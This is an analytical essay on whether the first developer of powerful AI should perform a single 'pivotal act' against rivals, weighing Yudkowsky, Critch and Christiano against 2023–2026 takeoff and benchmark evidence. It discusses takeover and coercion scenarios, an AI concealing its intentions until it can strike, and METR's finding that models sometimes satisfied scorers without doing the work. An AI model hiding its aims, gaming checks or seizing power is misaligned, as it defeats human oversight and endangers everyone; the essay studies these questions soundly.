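# How evidence from 2023 to 2026 on AI takeoff and offensive capability bears on the case for a single decisive act

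## What a decisive act is and why some think one is needed

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about what the first developer of very powerful AI should do with it. Some writers hold that the developer should use it to carry out a *decisive act*, a single large action that stops all other parties from building dangerous AI. Advocates call this a "pivotal act". Others hold the *process view*, that safety should come from many smaller steps by many people and institutions, with no single actor forcing the outcome. The researcher Andrew Critch argues for this view in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

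The dispute matters only if AI can become far more capable than it is today. Both sides discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a capable person can, and superintelligence, AI well beyond that. They also discuss *AI alignment*, the work of making a system pursue what its makers want.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The usual starting point is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003.

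He begins by arguing that time is limited. Nobody can simply decide against AGI, he writes, because the necessary chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicts that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Ever weaker groups, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, will then gain the same ability. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argues, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.

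Yudkowsky argues that a cautious leader in AI development can't prevent catastrophe by building a system that is safe but weak. His example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe but wouldn't stop a careless laboratory (he repeatedly names Facebook's) from destroying the world six months later. On this view, the leader has to use its AI for one very large act while few or no others have a comparable system.

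Yudkowsky's usual example of a decisive act is "burn all GPUs". He does not advocate it, because it would require tiny machines to hunt for chips throughout the open world, and making them safe would be needlessly hard. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power a decisive act would take. He expects every real candidate to remain outside what people are willing to discuss in public.

Yudkowsky thinks no act exists that would stop every other AI project, that people could not already do without AI, and that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He says nobody in his community has named one. Other developers are about as able as the one trying to stop them and don't want to be stopped, so the act would need a system that can work out things its builders were nowhere near working out themselves, and a system like that is dangerous. He compares running it to running a nuclear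 core, which stays safe only while people maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. The builders also couldn't rehearse an act such as burning all GPUs through a thousand failed attempts, if only because people would notice.

Part of this argument is an inference from the failure of a small community to find what it searched for. The claim that rivals of equal ability cannot stop one another without superhuman help is also weaker than it looks, since rivals sometimes sign treaties.

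*AGI Ruin* concludes that survival requires a decisive act, that the act requires a strong and aligned AI, and that nobody is on course to align one, so it should not be read as a plan. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for "aligned", since he would accept a system that performed the task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

A delay of a few years is not a decisive act by itself. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the delay must either last as long as anyone needs it or come with a second plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety. One participant expected alignment to get easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to finish within OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world, which was then about six months.

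### Decisive advantage and the American nuclear monopoly

An actor who means to stop everyone else's AI projects needs enough power to do it over their objections. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme form of this power a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A developer might manage a decisive act with somewhat less, since stopping AI projects is a smaller task than dominating the world. It is unclear how much less, because the projects are in states with armies and, in several cases, nuclear weapons.

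Officials and experts regularly compare AI to the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and in theory it could have used those four years to make itself an unchallengeable world government (a "singleton"). Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes serious discussion of the options, one of which was to build up the arsenal, threaten other countries with it and, if necessary, carry out the threat. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike early. Within a few years the option was gone, because the Soviet Union could hit back.

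Whether the advantage was decisive remains a matter of opinion. A commenter in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, another online discussion, thinks it probably was, and that the United States could have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but chose not to push. The commenter also asks to hear from someone who knows the history better. The advantage may not have been decisive, because the American arsenal was small at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory and a large part of its army.

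Either way, the leader did not act. A participant in the same discussion guesses that killing millions of people outside self-defence was politically unacceptable, and adds that whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends partly on the values of whoever holds it. A purely technical account leaves this out, since a government or company can have the means for a decisive act and still decline to use them.

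The laggard's position is more worrying. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, treats superintelligence as decisive in the way the atomic bomb was, which gives the leader a strong incentive to use it at once. If the United States were three months from superintelligence and China six, China might consider whether to give up or do something desperate, such as strike American data centres. The commentary also says the same fear could lead to a deal if everyone felt it early enough.

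### Three questions about takeoff

The size of anyone's lead depends on the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who argue about whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow" often mean different things by those words.

AI takeoff may be *continuous*, meaning that progress follows its earlier trend without large jumps; *fast*, in calendar time; or *local*, meaning that one project gains far more capability than all the others. It can have some of these properties without the others. In the scenario behind the Astral Codex Ten commentary, many small improvements compound and the passage to superintelligence takes about a year, which is extremely fast but doesn't require a jump. A fast takeoff need not be local, since several companies could go through it side by side. The atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power, and for the first four years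 only the United States had it.

Locality matters most directly for a decisive act because it gives the leader an advantage to act with. But speed can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, its advantage is a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. With a doubling every six months, a three-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.4. With two doublings a month, the same lead is worth a factor of 64. This arithmetic doesn't show how fast AI will actually improve or whether a factor of 64 would be enough. The commentary applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If these trail the leading companies by a year or two and the takeoff lasts a year or two, then when the leaders pass human level, the open models will be only a little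 better than the best systems were at the start of the takeoff.

Continuity also matters. If progress is continuous, weaker versions of the dangerous abilities and faults should appear first, while there is still time to study and argue about them. If progress comes in jumps, evidence about today's systems is much less useful.

### The argument as six premises

Taken apart, the case for a decisive act comes to six claims.

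- The *spread premise*: soon after one developer can build AI able to cause a catastrophe, others can too, and some will use it unsafely.
- The *lead premise*: for some period the first developer will hold AI far stronger than anyone else's.
- The *offence premise*: such AI could disable rival projects faster than they could defend themselves or recover.
- The *strength premise*: no AI weak enough to be plainly safe would be strong enough for the act.
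- The *control premise*: the AI could be made to carry out the act as ordered and do nothing more.
- The *coordination premise*: agreement among developers and states will not come in time.

Somebody who recommends a decisive act needs five of these premises, all except the strength premise. If the strength premise is false, the act gets easier and safer, because a modest system would be enough. If it is true, anyone who wants the act has to build and run the very kind of AI that everybody fears. Yudkowsky asserts the strength and spread premises without qualification, and he despairs of the control premise.

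The spread and lead premises are in slight tension. The argument works only if rivals will eventually catch up, which gives the leader a reason to hurry, but will take longer than a few weeks, which gives it time to act. Yudkowsky's two years would meet both conditions, provided that the leader's AI is far enough ahead during that time.

The offence premise is related to *offence dominance*, where attacking is so much easier than defending that defenders cannot keep up at a bearable cost. The premise supports the case for a decisive act in two ways. First, it makes the act feasible, since the leader has to be able to knock out every rival, including rivals who expect it, and keep them down. Second, it makes the act seem necessary, because a weaker and later AI still threatens everyone only if attack is much easier than defence. If defence had the upper hand, a laggard that got its dangerous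 AI two years late would face a world that the leader's stronger AI had already helped to protect. The laggard's AI could do only limited damage, so the leader could let it exist.

Whether a decisive act is necessary and whether it is feasible may depend on different facts. If AI made it easy to create a pandemic but left data centres hard to destroy, stopping the laggards would look urgent, but nobody would be able to do it. If AI instead made computer networks easy to wreck while the public stayed fairly safe from any attack, the leader could disable its rivals but would have much less reason to. Evidence on cyber attack bears mostly on feasibility and evidence on biological weapons mostly on necessity, so a finding in one field can't simply replace a finding in the other.

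### From a decisive act to a treaty

MIRI, the organisation most closely tied to the idea, has since put its hopes in other approaches. A 2017 MIRI strategy text described a "minimal aligned AGI", a system with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up, explains that the development of such a system was the outcome MIRI would find least surprising if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI itself. In December 2020 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed.

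In a 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for shutting down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for immediate multinational agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made an international halt the organisation's main policy aim. MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project if governments later decide to.

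In the update, MIRI wrote that the difficulties of a treaty are so obvious that until recently it had much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation". It changed its view because its hope of a technical solution in time had fallen, and because the public and policymakers had turned out more receptive than it expected. MIRI still thought such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but it thought everything else even less likely to. One staff member dissented in a footnote, wanting more of the effort to stay in research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* also described the new hope as relative. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier AI research internationally.

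Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would consider the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, identifies points where AI development could be controlled. A handful of firms make advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. The largest data centres draw as much power as a small city and are visible from orbit. There may be only hundreds or low thousands of people able to improve the algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a first sketch and warn that a shutdown gets harder every month because better algorithms need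 fewer chips.

Researchers at MIRI have also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead safely. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁵ that about 30 models had already passed by 2025, and move every cluster larger than 16 top-end Nvidia H100-class chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities. If sanctions and other measures failed, Article XII would allow narrow cyber or military operations against a facility building superintelligence.

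That last provision keeps the older argument's aim of stopping every dangerous project on Earth, by force in the worst case. But states would supply the force, under rules they have agreed on and with means they already have, so nobody has to build and control a superhuman AI first. MIRI still accepts the spread premise, no longer counts on the control premise, and is now trying to make the coordination premise false. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the claim that only a dangerously strong AI could stop all the others, because states could in principle do everything in it without AI. By MIRI's own account, they lack the political will to do so.

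### What one would expect to see by 2026

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to the book on behalf of the authors' AI company, Mechanize, objects that the book's claims can't be falsified. The objection has some merit, because several of the premises concern AI that does not exist yet, and no observation made beforehand can settle them. But each of these premises makes some observations more likely than others.

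If the spread premise is true, we should expect rivals to reach any given level of ability within a year or two of the leader, the cost of reaching it to fall, open-weight models to follow soon after, and at least some developers to release strong systems with poor safeguards. If it is false, we should expect dangerous abilities to stay with one or two companies, or everyone who acquires them to handle them with care. Yudkowsky's "five others within two years" refers to the ability to destroy the world, so the nearest test is to count how many developers match lesser milestones within two years.

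A growing margin for the front-runner, especially once its own AI starts to speed up its research, would support the premise that one company will pull away from the others. Several companies taking turns in first place, with margins of months that stay level or shrink, would be evidence against it. A close race in 2026 wouldn't refute the premise, because the leader might pull away only later, when AI does nearly all of the research. It would be stronger evidence against the premise if AI were already doing a large share of the research and the gaps had still not widened.

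If the offence premise is true, AI should find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders using similar AI can repair them, well-protected targets should fall, and victims should recover slowly. Defenders patching flaws first, or recovering within days, would be evidence against it. Successful attacks support the premise only in part, because breaking into one company falls far short of permanently disabling all of them. In biology, the supporting evidence would be AI giving untrained people a large advantage in dangerous laboratory work, with no matching gain in detection or treatment.

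The strength premise is the hardest to confirm by observation because it claims that no weak act would be enough. Each year that nobody names such an act slightly supports the premise, but a single good example would refute it. For instance, a plainly harmless system might make it possible to verify a ban on dangerous training, which would remove the main obstacle to a ban.

If the control premise is true, systems should keep to their orders as they grow more capable, including on long tasks where nobody checks each step. Otherwise, they should exceed their orders, and more capable systems should do so in more consequential ways. But Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that many problems will first appear only at higher levels of capability, and that a system may learn to look better aligned than it is. If he is right, good behaviour today is weak evidence for the premise, while a system that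 already exceeds its orders on ordinary work is fairly strong evidence against it.

If the last premise, about coordination, is true, we would expect warnings and accidents to pass without binding limits, and voluntary promises to give way under competition. If it is false, we would expect governments to be moving towards limits they can check. The stages in MIRI's summary offer a way to measure that movement. MIRI imagines the United States and China starting with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then opening secure channels between senior officials and notifying each other of major training runs, then negotiating limits on training and jointly testing how to verify them, and only then signing a full agreement. MIRI gives no dates for these stages, and two governments could reach the second and never go further.

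## The case for many smaller steps by many parties

Critch set out the process view in two essays in 2022. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI leaves every other project running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. They disagree on what the first group should do about it.

Critch criticizes a company that plans to shut down its rivals by force. He counts as force anything that breaks, or threatens to break, the usual norms of private property and public communication, even if it injures no one directly. The company might wipe competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, flood the media with campaigns to have them closed by law, or demonstrate a powerful weapon and then bargain.

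### How the plan harms the company and alarms its rivals

A company with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice the hostility and stop cooperating. He also expects that as the company grows and employees no longer know each other well, a recruit who voices an outsider's opinion will start to look like someone who might betray the plan. A chief executive would have reason to fear that an engineer who is willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and turn the AGI on his own employer. And if the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the company down or defend themselves.

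Staff also change jobs and talk, so rivals find out about the plan. The rivals then fear for their hardware and even their own safety, because a raid on a data centre could go wrong. Critch thinks this fear makes them more desperate to finish first and more willing to take risks. If so, the plan does damage years before anybody can carry it out, even if nobody ever can.

Critch bases these predictions on how organisations tend to behave, and he gives no example of a company that went through this. He says that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the decisive-act philosophy in 2022. A government project with strict secrecy might avoid some of the problems, but it would probably still cause fear abroad if the secret got out.

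### The step Critch calls fallacious

Critch has heard dozens of people argue for a decisive act. They say that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group with a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause it. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write "the world allows" in the second. He says the conclusion doesn't follow because the group doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before AGI, he argues, a company will probably develop AI abilities that surprise people. The company can show these abilities to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

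This breaks the inference, but a defender can repair it by adding the coordination premise that outsiders won't act in time. Most of the disagreement is about that premise.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, for use against an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a state that is building one recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning this. His example of a good outcome is an "immune system" for AI, with a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. The world could reach this outcome by a decisive act, if one institution imposed the whole system, or by a process in which several states and companies each built and installed parts of it.

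Critch considers the second route safer, because the change comes in pieces, and easier, because it doesn't alarm people everywhere, but he does not claim that it will succeed. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak and plainly safe AI could do the job alone, and he sees this as a reason why no single actor should try.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Critch's plan requires a demonstration for outsiders, which would be impossible if dangerous AI arrived without weaker predecessors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that it will have powerful predecessors. He reasoned that a slightly worse AGI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect on the world. Very powerful systems should therefore have transformed the economy before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly supports this, with nuclear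 weapons as the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary, adds that even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve in British economic output.

Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists this definition alongside Bostrom's categories, in which a takeoff is slow if it lasts decades or centuries and moderate if it lasts months or years.

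*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human labour perfectly and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which together with ordinary growth is enough to double the economy. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, even though AI goes from almost nothing to about three-quarters of the economy in five years.

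If AI output grew tenfold each year, the takeoff would instead count as fast. The first one-year doubling of the economy would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people do, after four years in which it had added about 12% to the economy. But both curves are smooth, so the test measures speed as well as continuity, and a takeoff could fail it without a jump.

Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, seems to have become less confident in it. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, at about 30%. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a reappraisal of Yudkowsky's list, reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. If this second-hand report is accurate, he now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

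### Using weaker systems instead of one great act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano calls the idea of a decisive act misguided. He argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger from unaligned AI in less dramatic ways, such as advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Badly secured computers are a plausible example, since securing them leaves a hostile system fewer machines to spread to.

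The case for smaller steps depends heavily on AI improving gradually. Christiano expects AI to help with research in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks that by then it can also greatly speed up work on alignment. Researchers can meanwhile study faults such as deception in systems too weak to do much harm. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that starting from Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs may make readers think the situation is more hopeless than it is, because helping to pause AI or to align the next generation of systems is a different task and may need a much less powerful AI.

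Christiano also objects to how much power Yudkowsky's examples require. In many of them, a company gains overwhelming force and then uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano argues that the same force would let the company dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. He concedes that limiting AI through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

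A slower takeoff would probably also give the leader a smaller advantage in capability, and so fewer ways to carry out a decisive act. A developer whose AI is only somewhat better than everyone else's can't count on a new technology to disable every rival before they understand what is happening. It would have to rely on methods like sabotage and military strikes, which states know how to recognise and respond to. A failed attempt could leave the dangerous projects running, reduce trust between their governments, and perhaps start a war.

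### Replies from those who favour a decisive act

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay line by line in 2021. He accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but denies that they must matter much. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He adds that regulation might keep useful AI from spreading through the economy until a system arrives that can get around the regulators. His main forecast is that economic growth stays at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies.

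Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee comparison: he argues that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, while developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. This seems a good answer about ability, but it is weaker on behaviour, where Yudkowsky has a separate argument. A hostile AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because people would catch it if it didn't, while one that could hide everything would have a reason to strike. A small, smooth gain in concealment could therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour. Christiano points out that training selects against systems that conceal their abilities, since developers keep rewarding impressive work. But a system can show its abilities and still hide its intentions.

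Gradual progress also helps only if useful abilities come before dangerous ones, as one participant in the wider debate observed. If AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe before it can do much to prevent one, gradual progress just brings the dangerous period sooner. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* reaches a similarly qualified view, that a slow takeoff is likelier to end well but isn't unambiguously safer.

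Yudkowsky uses Covid to question whether anyone would heed a warning. The world was alarmed, but once rich countries had most of their vaccines, nobody rushed to build more factories. Christiano grants much of this. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and Covid lowered his estimate. He doesn't expect a strong consensus about catastrophic AI before such systems already pose a serious risk each year, and he thinks AI could go from having large effects to making the world unrecognisable in a matter of months. These concessions weaken the process view more than the chimpanzee example does, because a process with many participants needs time and agreement.

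Another critic of Critch distinguished between causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests might cause, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Likewise, a careful AI project that waits for many partners may cause less harm itself but let a careless project overtake it. The critic also feared that treating decisive acts as villainous would stop people from studying them, a concern he held even if there were only a 10% chance that one would prove necessary. An opponent in the same exchange put the chance that a planned decisive act will be the solution at 2 to 5%. He added that searching for one such act leads people to overlook measures that would each improve the odds a little, such as getting a fifth of developers to take safety seriously each year.

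### Who has the right to do it

A company with a large lead, an AI that obeyed it, and a reliable way to disable every rival might still have no right to disable them. Nobody elected the company, and the people who would bear the consequences of a mistake did not agree to the risk. They also could not hold it to account afterwards, since any power able to stop every AI project on Earth could probably ignore a court or a parliament. Critch describes the choice as partly one between doing the most good alone and respecting boundaries and consent. Better data on AI capability can show what the company could do and how bad the alternatives are, but it cannot show who has the right to decide for everyone else.

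Defenders of a single decisive act can reply that nobody consented to extinction either, and that asking permission makes little sense if the delay would kill everyone. This reply is strong if catastrophe is nearly certain, but the company itself would be judging whether it is.

Critch's proposal has a legitimacy problem too. Yudkowsky asked him who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. Yudkowsky said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan seemed less frightening because it was vaguer. States acting together have a better claim to authority than a company does, because they have laws and treaties that a company lacks. But a coalition of governments can still coerce other countries, and many governments do not answer to their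 own people.

### What the process view predicts

If the process view is right, dangerous abilities should have appeared first in weak, visible forms between 2023 and 2026. AI should have become useful for repairing software and for safety research before it could overpower anyone. Demonstrations should have changed officials' minds, and different institutions should have taken on different jobs, such as testing models or securing computers. A major ability that appeared without a weaker version first would count against the view, as would AI that helped people build more powerful systems much more than it helped them make those systems safe.

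The technical part of the forecast could come true without the political part. If progress were smooth but people ignored the warnings, that would support Christiano's view of the technology, but Critch's plan would lack the outsiders it depends on.

Smooth progress is also weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it first appears. One defender of the gradual view guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and were on course for $10 billion two or three years later, and complained that believers in a fast takeoff made no comparable predictions. His opponent replied that a fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of today's AI. Since Christiano's view requires steady growth and Yudkowsky's only permits it, each year of such growth should still count somewhat in Christiano's favor. Christiano's own test remains open because world output has not yet doubled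 in four years, let alone in one.

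## Whether progress has been smooth: benchmark scores and task length

World output can't yet settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, so this section looks at the AI systems directly. Two measures go back to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One is the length of the tasks a system can complete, and the other is an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score.

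### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays programmers to do a range of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and times them. According to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), a question about a programming language's syntax takes a few seconds, speeding up a program that tests financial trades takes about eight hours, and the hardest tasks take about 30 hours.

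METR then gives the same tasks to an AI system and records how often it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is h, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b), which is always shorter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, so b is a little over 0.5. A small b means that the system fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones.

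A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the task takes human programmers, not how long the AI works, so it depends on whom METR timed. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the programmers were generally skilled but often new to the particular problem, and a specialist might have been up to ten times as fast.

### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

METR (2026) rebuilt its test in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the values below come from that version. The values for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the last value comes from METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

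| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
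| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

People quote different doubling times for this series because they fit the trend line to different periods. METR's January figures are 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. These correspond to growth by factors of roughly 4, 7 and 17 a year. The line has become steeper, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. Switching to the new set lowered METR's task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

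On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a further mistake, this time in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated task length for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR later estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. At that rate, the cut to Opus 4.6 equals about a month of progress.

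The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor does not affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers.

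### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026 the best systems could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of their ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. Those estimates differ by 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress, so a smaller sudden gain would be very hard to detect in systems at this level.

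METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Its figures for how long people take are also weakest for long tasks, because it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert also reports a METR finding that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the AI had satisfied the automatic scorer without properly doing the work, which inflates the longest horizons.

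Better measurements are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee points out that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press accounts relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a weakness of METR's longest tasks now affects much more of the test.

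### The capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI produces the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which Todd describes as a combination of 37 benchmarks. A plain average would be hard to interpret, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI instead estimates ability and difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a related index of mathematics questions. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

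σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model gains little by passing questions that every recent model passes, and gains more by passing hard ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's pages on the index. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, for the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI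 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These figures agree well with METR's. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon should double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and about every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement doesn't show that AI is improving at the same rate in other areas.

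To find out what kind of speed-up had occurred, Epoch AI also fitted eight types of curve to four measures of progress. It then checked how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it, mainly those from the following six months. Two straight lines best described the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, with one line for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The second line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

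### A test for a jump

Whether a new model is a jump depends on how much progress people expected since the last one. The test is how many months the gain would have taken at the earlier rate. For a horizon that had been doubling every *T* months and grows from *H*₁ to *H*₂, this is *T* × log₂(*H*₂/*H*₁) months. For the ECI, it is the points gained divided by the earlier points per month. Subtracting the months that actually passed gives the size of the jump, which is also roughly how much warning time people lost.

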